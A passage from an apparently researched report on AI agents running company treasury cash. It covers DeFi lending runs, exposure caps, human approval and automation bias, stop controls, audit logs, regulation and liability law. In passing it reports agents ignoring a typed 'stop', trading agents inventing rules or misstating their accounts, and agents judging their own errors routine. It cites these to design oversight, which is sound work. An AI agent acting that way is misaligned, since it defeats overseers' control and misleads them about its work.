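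Spark came through much better because its governance had voted months earlier, in January, to remove rsETH from its approved collateral. About 90% of deposits in its core markets were on loan during the crisis, apart from two short spikes, and lenders could keep withdrawing. Spark took in $1.6 billion in the ten days after the theft.

### Claims of early exit

Some operators claim that their agents got out in time. Zyfai, whose agents lend users' stablecoins, said they had spotted the Aave problem early, moved to safer pools and held cash when no pool looked safe. Bankless reported this claim but told its readers to be sceptical because it was the company's own account.

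The Aave figures make the claim plausible but don't confirm it. Zyfai had about $9 million in deposits that month, according to Machines and Money, a newsletter whose author owns Zyfai's token. Aave had $665 million of USDC available on the day of the theft, so Zyfai's agents could have withdrawn their deposits at almost any time that evening, as could a person who had set up a phone alert. An agent managing $1 billion of USDC couldn't have withdrawn it all, however early it noticed the problem.

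Machines and Money also claims that Zyfai's agents moved users' money just before USR failed in March. Li and Xu found that lenders withdrew only $1.36 million from the affected markets during that event. If Zyfai's agents were lending in those markets, they probably moved no more than about 15% of Zyfai's deposits. Neither account gives the time and amount of each withdrawal. Zyfai could settle the question by publishing these details, since every transfer is on a public ledger.

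Even if an agent were proven to have exited one position early, that would be weak evidence that it could do so again. An agent can respond to a falling price or a shortage of cash, but on Plume the shortage was the first clear sign of trouble, and by then the lenders couldn't withdraw.

### When everyone leaves at once

The first depositors to leave a damaged market get all their money back, so the rest share the whole loss. If a market has deposits T, a hidden loss U and available cash I, those who stay lose this share of their money:

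U/(T − I)

If a lending market with $100 million of deposits and $60 million of cash loses $10 million, the average loss is 10%. But the first $60 million withdrawn is paid in full, so the whole loss falls on the remaining $40 million, which loses 25%. Withdrawing early is therefore sensible for each depositor, even if the loss is only a rumour, so a sound market can run out of cash.

In June 2026 the firm that vouched for the reserves of msUSD, a dollar token, ended its coverage. Lenders had emptied the main msUSD market 70 hours before the token's price fell. The vault that had lent there paid departing depositors with cash from an unrelated market until that market was empty too. Depositors also left the same manager's other vaults. Li and Xu report that the manager's vaults lost 65% of their deposits within ten days, although only one of them had lent against msUSD.

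A run can be far larger than the loss behind it. When the issuer of the token USD0++ cut its early redemption price in January 2025, lenders withdrew $401.8 million from lending markets. Li and Xu put the loss to depositors in those markets at $394. After the KelpDAO theft, Galaxy counted $8.45 billion leaving Aave in two days. It reported that the run also spread to lending protocols with little or no connection to rsETH, including Morpho.

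These problems also occur outside blockchains. A company with $10 million in the Reserve Primary Fund in 2008 stood to lose only about $100,000 from Lehman's failure. But once the fund stopped redemptions, the company couldn't use any of the $10 million to pay wages, even though it would still have been within its exposure cap.

### Agents that react alike

The evidence that agents with similar models and data would all join a run together varies a lot in quality.

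Economists have shown that simple automatic programs spread financial stress even without AI agents. *In the Shadow of Bank Runs* (Du, Sonawane and Watsky, 2025) traces what happened after USDC's issuer lost access to $3.3 billion at Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. Contracts that automatically swap USDC for other stablecoins spread the stress to Dai and several others. The New York Fed's *Synthetic Stablecoins and Financial Stability* (2026) describes how the design of another group of dollar tokens turned the market shock of 10 October 2025 into a self-reinforcing spiral, as falling prices forced investors to cut their borrowing.

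The clearest real case of herding by language models is still the rush into one memecoin on DX Terminal Pro. It shows that such herding can happen, but not how likely it is in a treasury. The European Central Bank's simulations of fund withdrawals are closer to treasury work, but they didn't involve language models.

Nobody has yet demonstrated a run by AI treasury agents. Aldasoro and Desai warn that widespread use of similar models or providers "could introduce correlated behaviors", and they recommend simulating many agents together before any system-wide use. The warning is a reasonable conjecture, but their experiments tested one agent at a time.

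Using different models may not help much if the agents have similar exit rules. Suppose a market has $1 billion of deposits, of which $800 million is on loan. One hundred agents each have $5 million in it and instructions to withdraw when 90% of deposits are on loan. Once other depositors have withdrawn $111 million, the share reaches 90% and only $89 million of cash is left. The agents all try to withdraw their combined $500 million, but there is only enough cash to repay 17 of them in full.

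The exit rule may have worked every time in past data because few others were using it. A company can set its threshold at 85% to exit before others, but other companies can do the same, and the company cannot know how many have. It is safer to assume that the exit will fail and to limit how much money depends on it.

### What the $50 million company would have lost

The $50 million company from the earlier example limits on-chain lending to $2 million in total and $800,000 in any one market, with at most $1.2 million dependent on any one oracle or type of collateral. It bans borrowing and keeps the rest of its money in government money market funds and a bank. The table shows how similar events could affect the company if its agent had filled every cap.

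| Event | Worst result for the company | Limit that matters |
|---|---|---|
| A collapse like Stream's | Loses $800,000 in one market, or $1.2 million if two markets accept the same collateral | Market and collateral caps |
| A price error like Aave's in March | Loses nothing | Ban on borrowing |
| A theft like KelpDAO's | Loses up to $800,000 in an affected market and can't withdraw the rest of its $2 million for days or weeks | Total on-chain cap |
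| A run on a vault manager | Can't withdraw up to $2 million | Total on-chain cap |
| A frozen money market fund | Can't withdraw $10 million | Cap of 20% per fund and the liquidity floor |

All the losses stay within the $2 million the company decided it could bear. The caps protect less against delays in withdrawing money. One of USR's lending markets stayed at least 99% lent out for 100 days, and a market for a related token did so for 136 days. Either would have breached the company's 90-day maturity limit even if the agent did nothing.

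These cases suggest changes to the company's limits. It should define a market by its blockchain as well as its name, because lenders of the same token on Aave could have lost nothing on Ethereum but 71% on Mantle. It should also apply one shared cap to all vaults run by the same manager, which would have limited how much money the msUSD run could freeze.

The third change is to the liquidity floor. If the agent counts on-chain deposits as same-day cash whenever a withdrawal is possible, it would have counted USDC on Aave on the morning of 18 April and found it unavailable two days later. Those deposits should count as zero toward the floor. With $10 million in each of four government funds, the company could then lose access to one fund and still have $30 million, which is above its $20 million floor. If two funds froze in the same week, it would have $20 million left in the others, plus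 any bank balance.

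## Supervising, stopping and recording the agent

With two funds frozen and only $20 million available, the $50 million company has no room for another mistake. Someone may want to check the agent's next order or stop the agent altogether, and it is better to learn how before a crisis.

### Before, by exception or afterwards

A person can approve every action in advance, approve only the unusual ones, or review the agent's work afterwards.

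| Form of review | What the person sees | Time available | Errors it can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | One proposed order and the agent's reasons | Minutes to hours, until the bank's cut-off time | A wrong payee, amount or purpose | The person sees only what the agent chose to propose |
| Approval of exceptions | The orders that software has flagged, with evidence | The same, but for fewer orders | Unusual payees, amounts or timing | Mistakes that look routine go through |
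| Review afterwards | Settled transactions, bank records and results | Days or weeks | Repeated small errors and a lean towards risk | It comes too late to prevent a final loss |

Software outside the agent should decide which orders count as exceptions, because an agent that decides this for itself can treat its own mistakes as routine.

Review afterwards usually relies on samples. If a share e of transactions is wrong, a random sample of n transactions contains at least one error with probability:

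1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If 2% of transactions contain errors, a reviewer who samples 50 a month has a 64% chance of finding an error in the first month and a 95% chance within three months. That is soon enough to correct an agent that wastes a little on transfer fees, but far too late to stop a fraud. The sample includes only transactions the agent made, so to find payments it missed, the reviewer has to start from the list of bills that fell due.

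### A nine-second approval

In 2026 the bank J.P. Morgan published an invented scenario that shows how little an approval can involve. Overnight, an agent detects that a manufacturer's supplier has changed the currency of its invoices, which would leave a $2.3 million currency mismatch over the quarter. The agent prepares a currency hedge, with three quotes and a two-sentence summary. In the morning, the manufacturer's treasurer in London approves the hedge in nine seconds.

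At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, a person can read 36 words in nine seconds. That is enough time for the treasurer to read the summary, but not to open the payment file and check whether the supplier really changed its currency. If the file is wrong, the hedge creates the risk it was supposed to remove. J.P. Morgan explains that the approval could be quick because the hedge fell within limits that people had already authorised. In that case, the approval adds little protection beyond the limits.

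The chief financial officer in the same scenario does better. The company's software simulates 4,000 possible futures. The company breaches a loan condition within 60 days in 12% of them, so the software recommends drawing on a credit line. The officer thinks the assumptions look out of date and sends the question to the weekly risk committee, which has days to test the inputs.

J.P. Morgan also warns that more cautious systems can escalate so many decisions that staff go back to manual work or approve everything without looking. Suppose an agent prepares 100 orders a day, one of them wrong, and the treasurer has an hour a day to check the orders a filter flags. A moderate filter flags 90% of wrong orders and 5% of sound ones, or about six orders a day, which leaves ten minutes for each. A stricter filter flags 98% of wrong orders and 20% of sound ones, or about 21 a day, which leaves three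 minutes for each. If the treasurer recognises 90% of wrong orders in ten minutes but 60% in three, the moderate filter stops 81% of wrong orders and the stricter one stops 59%.

### Experiments on accepting a computer's advice

The recognition rates in that example are made up, but experiments in other fields show how readily people accept wrong advice from a computer. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students do a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students with the aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, although fully reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

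Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans next to suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

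A second approver may not help much. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews missed as many of a computer's failures as people working alone. Dual approval still makes it harder for one employee to steal, which is what banks designed it to do.

Serious treasury errors are rare, which makes a treasurer more likely to miss them, even though checking a bank account number is easier than a radiologist's task of reading an ambiguous scan. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search images for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

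*Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* (2026), a letter to the editor of The Business Times, argues that banks should revisit their escalation points as agents take on new tasks. Companies should measure their oversight too. A company can plant wrong orders among the real ones, with software that discards them after approval, and count how many the approver stops. Even if the approver stops all of 20 planted orders, the approver's true catch rate could be as low as 86% at the usual 95% confidence level. The company can also ask the approver to look up one fact independently before the agent's recommendation appears. For the London hedge, that would be the currency in the supplier's contract.

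### Speed and volume

Regulators doubt human review for a different reason. In *Agents of change*, a June speech to a European Central Bank forum, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) said it was "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a person in the loop for every action an agent takes. She was discussing agents that trade in financial markets and agents that shop for consumers. *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026) reports that she went further when answering questions at the forum, saying that human review is unrealistic at the speed of agentic trading. Her speech raised the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a meltdown. She added that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

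Delay is a weak objection to human review in most company treasuries. If the machinery maker's $11.5 million waits two hours for approval, the company loses nothing as long as the order reaches the fund before its cut-off time. Missing the cut-off costs about $1,260, one day's interest at 4%. Delay matters more for a €5 million hedge. If the euro typically moves 0.5% in a day, a two-hour wait might change the price by about $8,000, but the company is as likely to gain as to lose.

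Her objection applies better to on-chain positions. In March 2026, liquidators finished liquidating Aave's borrowers in two minutes, and after the KelpDAO theft, lenders had about 11 hours to exit, mostly overnight. People have to choose the exit rule for such positions in advance, or keep the amount small enough that a late exit is bearable.

In ordinary treasuries, the number of approvals is a bigger problem than their speed.

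### What a stop control must do

Whoever reviews the agent needs a way to stop it. A working stop control first blocks new actions at the bank or wallet, where the agent can't override it, and cancels pending orders. It has to cover every login and channel the agent uses. Typing "stop" into a chat is only another soft limit, which the agent can ignore, as Summer Yue found with her inbox.

The company should be able to stop the agent at any hour without help from its software vendor or anyone else. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the European Union's securities regulator, expects investment firms to be able to suspend outsourced trading algorithms without the supplier's consent or intervention.

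The next step is to deal with open positions. A holding in a government money market fund can stay where it is, but a term deposit may renew automatically on Monday, and a two-part transaction may be half finished. Suppose the agent is replacing a hedge on a €5 million bill because the hedge expires too early, and someone stops it after it has closed the old contract but before it has opened the new one. If the euro then rises 2% overnight from $1.10, the stop will have added $110,000 to the company's bill.

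Freezing an agent that manages on-chain borrowing carries a similar danger, because the agent can no longer add collateral in time to prevent liquidation. An organisation that owes $700,000 against $1 million of ether, with a debt limit of 80% of the collateral's value, faces liquidation if ether falls by 12.5%. If liquidators repaid the whole loan and received a 5% bonus, the organisation would lose an extra $35,000 of collateral to them.

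Payroll and other due payments must continue. The safest arrangement keeps wages independent of the agent. Staff send the payroll file to the bank under their own login, and a standing instruction sells enough fund units to cover the wages. If the agent prepared any payments before a suspected hijacking, a person should compare the payees with the company's own file before releasing the payments.

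Finally, a named person takes over from the agent, with a deputy for holidays. That person needs working logins, a list of open positions and payments due in the next few days, and authority to act on them. Without the logins, stopping the agent at 2 p.m. on Thursday could mean missing the 3 p.m. cut-off for Friday's wages.

Separate stop controls are therefore better than one button for everything. Mistakenly stopping new investments costs the machinery maker about $1,260 a day, so any member of the treasury team should be able to stop them alone. Stopping outgoing payments can do much more harm, so the company should do so only when it suspects fraud or hijacking, and should have the replacement procedure ready. As an intermediate measure, the company can restrict the agent to returning money to the company's own bank account, much as the sentinel in a Morpho vault can only reduce risk.

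### Knight Capital, 2012

A well-known failure to stop an automated system involved software that did not use AI. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, started using new code to route customers' orders. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the company, a technician had copied the code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders switched it on. The function kept sending orders because it no longer registered when the customers' orders were complete.

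A fault at Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected these positions, but nothing connected that limit to the software that sent orders. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alarms, and nobody acted on them. Its main tool for monitoring positions relied on people watching a screen.

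Knight's staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, because the old function then started running on those too. Knight had no written procedure for an incident like this. Disconnecting all eight servers from the market would have stopped the problem, but someone needed to know that they were allowed to do this and how to do it.

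A treasury agent under a sound rate limit can't lose money nearly that fast. Confused staff could still make matters worse in the same way, for instance by restoring an old settings file that contains a payee they had removed for fraud. The company can test its staff's response cheaply by stopping the agent on an ordinary Thursday, warning the bank but not the treasury team, and checking whether Friday's wages arrive.

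### The decision record

Stopping an agent ends the damage, but people will still argue about who caused it. Christiana Aristidou, a technology lawyer whom Adoni interviewed, expects the first question in a lawsuit to be whether anyone can reconstruct what happened, not who is liable. For that she lists the user's original mandate, the data and context the agent received, and the controls, warnings and blocks that applied. A treasury agent's record needs these and a few other items.

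| What to store | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| The mandate, limits and permissions at that moment | Whether the agent had authority to act |
| Versions of the model, prompt and tools | Whether an update changed its behaviour |
| The data and messages it received, with times | Whether it acted on false or old information |
| Its proposals, including rejected ones and decisions to wait | What it tried to do, and what it failed to do |
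| Every check and its result | Whether the limits worked |
| The approver's name, the screen they saw and the time they took | Whether a person had a real chance to stop it |
| The order the bank or contract received, and the settlement | Where the money went |

Suppose the $3 million in the forged-email example had been sent. The software vendor argues that the company had let the agent add payees. The company blames an update that bypassed the payee check, and the bank says it received a valid order. All three may believe their own version. Stored permissions and version numbers would show which change allowed the payment. Without them, the company would have to build its case from whatever the vendor and the bank are willing to hand over.

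The record should include the agent's own explanation, but that explanation is weak evidence because trading agents often invented rules or misstated their accounts. Ordinary software around the agent should therefore write the record and store it where the agent can't edit it.

In J.P. Morgan's scenario, auditors can replay a decision. Replaying works for a fixed rule, but an AI agent may choose differently the second time, as Barton and colleagues' replays showed. The supplier may also have withdrawn the model by the time a court hears a dispute, so the company has to keep the agent's original output.

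Aristidou predicts that tamper-evident logs will become normal in financial markets. In a common design, software computes a digital fingerprint hₙ of each entry together with the previous fingerprint:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

H is a function whose result, the fingerprint, changes completely if anything in the entry changes. Altering Tuesday's entry therefore changes every later fingerprint. If the company sends the latest fingerprint to its auditor every evening, the auditor can detect the alteration. This lets the auditor check that nobody changed an entry later, but not that the entry was true when the software wrote it.

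### What supervisors require now

Most supervisory rules on automated trading and models are written for financial firms. The most detailed cover trading in the EU and are set out in MiFID II and its technical standards. ESMA published its briefing in February 2026 because national supervisors had been applying those rules differently. The briefing explains legally binding rules but is not itself binding.

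Under those rules, an order counts as algorithmic trading if a computer chooses its timing, price or quantity, even when a trader authorises it. The firm must have hard blocks on the price, value and volume of orders, and traders must not be able to override them alone. ESMA also recommends "soft blocks", which are warnings that a trader may override. These are unrelated to soft limits in a prompt. Value limits must apply to the whole order as well as its parts, so that an algorithm can't get around a $3 million limit by splitting a $10 million order into ten orders of $1 million.

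The trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk function must both monitor trading in real time. The head of the trading desk doesn't count as independent. Firms must test again after any material change, and ESMA warns that many small adjustments can add up to one. ESMA suggests that retraining a model or replacing a data feed should prompt a new test.

American guidance on models is much looser. The OCC, which regulates national banks, issued *Model Risk Management* (2026) in April with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation to replace guidance from 2011. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, sets no enforceable standards and excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. It could therefore cover a bank's statistical cash forecast but not the agent that acts on the forecast.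 The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks must still manage such agents under general risk management expectations.

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, applies its existing rules to AI, including the requirement that brokers have a reasonably designed system of supervision. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, suggests, but does not require, that firms store prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and decide where a person should oversee an agent. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that FINRA's 2027 report covers AI agents again.

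The Monetary Authority of Singapore has gone furthest in covering AI directly. Its guidelines, issued on 7 October 2026, apply to all financial institutions and every form of AI (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). They aren't in force yet. Digital Policy Alert lists start dates of October 2027 for the parts on oversight and risk management and October 2028 for controls over an AI system's life cycle. Institutions will also be accountable for AI that outside suppliers develop or run (CNA, 2026, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*). The authority plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on agents.

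An industry paper that the authority helped publish in July addresses the problems of a treasury agent more directly. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes the paper's proposed framework, which covers how firms authorise an agent's actions, when people step in and what to record at each decision. Firms do not have to adopt the framework.

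| Source | Whom it addresses | Legal force | Binds an ordinary company's treasury? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU algorithmic trading rules | Investment firms, banks providing investment services, and some direct members of trading venues | Binding; ESMA's briefing is not | No, unless the company is such a member |
| US model-risk guidance | Banks, mainly large ones | No enforceable standards | No |
| FINRA's rules and reports | Member brokers | Rules bind; suggestions in the reports don't | No |
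| Singapore's AI guidelines | Financial institutions | Supervisory expectations, from October 2027 | No |

The machinery maker can therefore let an agent place its cash without following any of these texts, though they could still affect it indirectly. If the company trades on an exchange through a broker's direct electronic connection, the broker is responsible for ensuring that its orders comply with EU rules and must apply its own checks to them. A group that owns a bank or a broker must follow the rules that apply to that subsidiary.

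An ordinary company could benefit from voluntarily adopting the requirement for an independent monitor. If its treasury team is small, the second monitor will have to come from elsewhere, perhaps the accounting department, and will need the authority to stop the agent without asking the treasurer.

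## Who bears the loss under contract and negligence law

If a monitor stops the agent too late, the company will want someone else to pay for the loss. It can't recover anything from the agent, because an AI agent isn't a legal person and can't own property, owe a duty or be sued. Courts therefore attribute the agent's actions to a person or a company. Solicitors Journal found no court decision directly about agents that plan and act for themselves, but cases about simpler software support the same conclusion.

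Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. According to Collyer Bristow's *How has AI impacted litigation?* (2025), a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument, treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and ordered the airline to pay the difference in fares.

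### A tool or an agent

Lawyers disagree about how to justify holding the user responsible. Some treat the AI agent as a tool, so its actions count as the user's own. Others draw an analogy to agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. Agency law distinguishes actual authority, which is what the principal has permitted, from apparent authority, which is what the principal's conduct has led an outsider to believe the principal has permitted.

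Treating an AI agent as a tool and treating it as an agent under agency law usually give the same answer. In Callway and Grevy's example, an AI agent drew on a credit line that its policy didn't mention. If the AI agent is a tool, the company borrowed the money, because its own software sent the request. Under agency law, the AI agent had no actual authority to borrow, but the request probably reached the bank through the company's usual channel, and the bank could rely on that.

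Agency law and the tool view can lead to different results if the bank knew about the limit. If the company had told the bank in writing that the agent may not borrow, agency law would probably free the company from the loan. On the tool view, the company would have to argue that the bank knew the request was a mistake, which is harder to prove. A company should therefore tell its banks what the agent may not do, whichever view the courts adopt.

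*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify three problems: the agent knows things its user doesn't, it has discretion over choices its instructions don't settle, and it may not be loyal to the user. For example, an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website leaves open which methods are acceptable and when the agent should check with the user. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on software that acts very fast and makes decisions people can't interpret.

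In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) argue against applying agency law directly. They use it to identify harms to avoid, and look to software engineering for ways to avoid them. For example, an AI agent must send its requests to another system, such as a bank's, through an interface, and that system can refuse them. But Desai and Riedl find that computer science has no equivalent of a human agent's duties to be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest, and they want developers to train AI agents to follow such duties.

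Desai and Riedl have the better argument where a company has lost money. A principal can sue a human agent who exceeds their authority, but an AI agent has no assets. Agency law can help decide whether an outsider may hold the company to a transaction, but to recover its loss, the company needs a claim against a person or business, such as the software vendor, an adviser or a bank.

### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

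The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, has given the fullest account of how such claims might work in England. It published its final statement on AI and liability on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement covers unintended harm. It doesn't bind courts, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted the group's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

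The Taskforce expects contract to settle most disputes between the businesses that supply and use an AI system. A contract can make even a careful vendor liable. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* gives the example of a vendor that guarantees a level of accuracy. If the system falls short of that level, the vendor has broken the contract.

Where no contract applies, the main route is negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and so caused a foreseeable loss. The Taskforce considers the developer of a narrow application, such as a treasury agent, more likely to be liable than the developer of the general-purpose model inside it, who can't foresee every use. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes that, oddly, the Taskforce's reasoning implies that a developer who issues updates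 to fix known risks may be more likely to have taken on a duty. The firm thinks developers will still issue updates, since failing to do so could itself be negligent.

A treasury's main difficulty with negligence is that its loss is purely financial, with no injury or property damage. English law seldom allows a negligence claim for such losses. The Taskforce's January draft required a "special relationship" in which one party has voluntarily assumed responsibility to the other. According to the draft, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts*, this "will generally (but not always) involve a contract". If the $50 million company buys its agent from a vendor that rents a model from a large AI laboratory, the company probably can't sue the laboratory for a bad investment.

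The Taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable when an AI system acting autonomously causes harm, unless that kind of act was unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* presents this as a warning to developers, but the company that runs a treasury agent is the deployer. The conclusion would help an outsider whom the agent harmed, but a company that loses its own money still needs a claim against the vendor.

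The company's position is better if it has hired an investment manager who uses the agent. Professionals must use reasonable skill and care, and the Taskforce considers that a professional who fails to investigate a new AI system properly or oversee its output is likely to be negligent. A professional may also be negligent for not using AI where a competent colleague would have. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the Taskforce's example of an auditor who fails to use AI to search for fraud among more transactions than people could check.

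**Causation** normally requires proof that the loss would not have happened without the defendant's fault. This can be hard to prove when nobody can tell how the agent would have behaved with correct data or limits. The Taskforce suggests that courts could use expert simulations, or draw inferences against a defendant whose failure to keep records caused the uncertainty. Both sides therefore have a reason to keep the decision record.

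Sometimes several parties are at fault but no single mistake was necessary for the loss. Suppose three data suppliers each carelessly overstate the cash available in a lending market, and any two of the errors would have persuaded the agent to lend. Each supplier can argue that the loss would have happened anyway. A court may ask instead whether each supplier materially contributed to the loss. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that English courts have applied this test mostly to industrial disease and clinical negligence, but the Taskforce sees no reason in principle why it couldn't cover AI.

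A court can also reduce the damages if the company was partly at fault, for example because it ignored the vendor's warnings or didn't step in when errors first appeared. This is called **contributory negligence**. A commercial user is more likely than a consumer to lose part of its claim this way.

### Tyndaris v MMWWVWM

In 2017 MMWWVWM, an investment company owned by the property investor Samathur Li Kin-kan, hired the Monaco firm Tyndaris to manage money using an AI system called K1. The system searched news and social media to gauge market sentiment, and Li's company wanted it to trade without human intervention. The amount under management reached $2.5 billion on paper, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019).

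On 14 February 2018 the account held a bet that US share prices would rise, but they fell after inflation turned out higher than expected. A stop-loss order closed the position after a 1.4% fall, at a loss of $20.5 million, and prices recovered within hours.

The argument was largely about whether K1 or people should have set the 1.4% stop-loss. Financial Advisor's *Who to take to court when a robot loses your fortune* reports that Li said Tyndaris had told him K1 would set the stop-loss itself each day, based on market conditions. His lawyers called the threshold "crude and inappropriate". Raffaele Costa, who ran Tyndaris, said he had told Li that people would set it. Daniel Mattes, whose company developed K1, said it wasn't designed to set stop-losses.

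Tyndaris sued for about $3 million in unpaid fees. Li's company counterclaimed for about $22 million in losses, alleging that Tyndaris had misrepresented what K1 could do. Tyndaris denied overselling the system or guaranteeing a profit. The High Court gave a procedural ruling in 2020, but the parties settled that May, so no English court decided either claim.

The case is still a useful warning because the dispute was about a limit. The parties had agreed to remove people from the trading decisions but apparently left no clear record of who would set the stop-loss. A schedule to the contract listing each limit, its value and the person responsible for it would have made this clear.

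### Quoine v B2C2

A company may also want to cancel a bad trade that its agent made with another program. English and Singaporean law let a party escape a contract it entered by mistake if the other side knew about the mistake. Programs don't know anything in the legal sense, so a court has to decide whose knowledge counts.

In April 2017 a fault at Quoine, a crypto exchange in Singapore, cut its systems off from outside price data. B2C2, a trading firm, used a program that sold ether at a fallback price of 10 bitcoin each whenever there were too few orders on the exchange to calculate a normal price. The program sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

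Four of the five judges in Singapore's Court of Appeal held Quoine liable for reversing the trades, as Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports. Because B2C2's program was deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, the majority looked at what its programmer knew. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the program's fallback price, and whether he had tried to take advantage of that. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* explains that the court considered his knowledge from when he wrote the program until it made the contract. Quoine's argument failed because the programmer had chosen the fallback price as a precaution.

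When an AI agent works out a new price for each trade, it is less clear that the programmer's knowledge should count. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind should count in that case. It could be the vendor's, that of the person who wrote the mandate, or that of the treasurer watching the agent. The UK Taskforce's statement does not answer this because, as Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, it does not cover how AI systems form contracts.

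Until a court decides the question, a company should assume that its agent's mistakes bind it. If the agent sells $1 million of tokens for $600,000 to someone else's program, the company can't cancel the sale just by proving that the agent misread the price. It would also have to prove that somebody behind the other program knew, or should have known, about the mistake. The agent's records could also hurt the company when the buyer makes the mistake. If they contain "the buyer has misplaced a decimal point, so sell quickly", the buyer's lawyers will argue that the company knew about the error.

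### Four ways to lose $2 million

If the $50 million company loses $2 million on-chain, its legal claims depend heavily on how the loss happened. Its limits are $2 million in total and $800,000 in any one market. The likely results below are for contracts governed by English law, leaving aside for now any term that limits the vendor's liability.

**The agent stayed within sound limits.** The agent has lent up to its limit in each of its three approved markets, and all three fail because they lend the same stablecoin. The company almost certainly bears the whole loss. The software did what the vendor had promised, and English law leaves a loss with whoever suffered it unless there is fault, a contractual guarantee or a special statute. The company could argue that a carefully designed agent would have noticed the danger and withdrawn the money, but it would have to prove that competent vendors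 were building agents that could do this, and that there was still cash to withdraw when the warning signs appeared.

**The limits were badly set.** Someone enters the limit for one market as $2 million instead of $800,000. The agent puts the full $2 million there, and only that market fails. With the right limit, the company would still have lost $800,000, so the bad limit caused only $1.2 million of the loss. If the company's treasurer made the mistake, the company bears the loss, because employees rarely have that much money and are seldom worth suing.

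If an outside adviser recommended the limit, the adviser may owe the $1.2 million. The company must prove that a competent adviser would not have recommended that limit and that it followed the advice. If the court finds the company 25% to blame because nobody checked the entry, the award falls to $900,000. The vendor may share the blame if its software treated a blank field as "no limit" and its instructions didn't mention this.

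If the company correctly enters a limit of $800,000 but the software lets $2 million through, the vendor probably owes the $1.2 million excess. What the company must prove depends on what the vendor promised. If the vendor promised that the software would block orders above the limit, the company must prove the promise, the setting, the order and the loss. If the vendor promised only to use reasonable care, the company must also prove that the vendor was careless, which may require access to its code and test results.

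A firm promise also helps the company when it is partly at fault. English courts generally don't reduce damages for contributory negligence when the defendant has broken a promise that didn't depend on taking care. The vendor therefore couldn't reduce the damages it owes by pointing out that the treasurer had ignored an alert, although the company must still take reasonable steps to limit its loss once it knows about the problem.

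A vendor might wrongly say that its agent checks every market's prices against a second source before lending, and a company using the agent might then lose $2 million in markets that such a check would have ruled out. If the company would not have lent on-chain at all without that assurance, it can claim the full $2 million.

The company must prove that the vendor made a false statement of fact and that it relied on the statement when it signed the contract. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, the vendor then has to prove that it had reasonable grounds for believing the statement. Misrepresentation is therefore the easiest of the four claims to prove against a careless vendor, provided that the statement was specific. A vague statement such as "Our agent keeps your money safe" would probably count as sales talk.

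Experienced buyers have a weaker case when a seller exaggerates. In 2026 Singapore's High Court dismissed a claim by crypto investors who said they had relied on a statement that the Babel group had $7 billion of cryptocurrency on its balance sheet. According to The Straits Times, the judge called the statement "hyperbolic sales puff" and noted that the investors were sophisticated and knew that a recent funding round had valued Babel at $2 billion.

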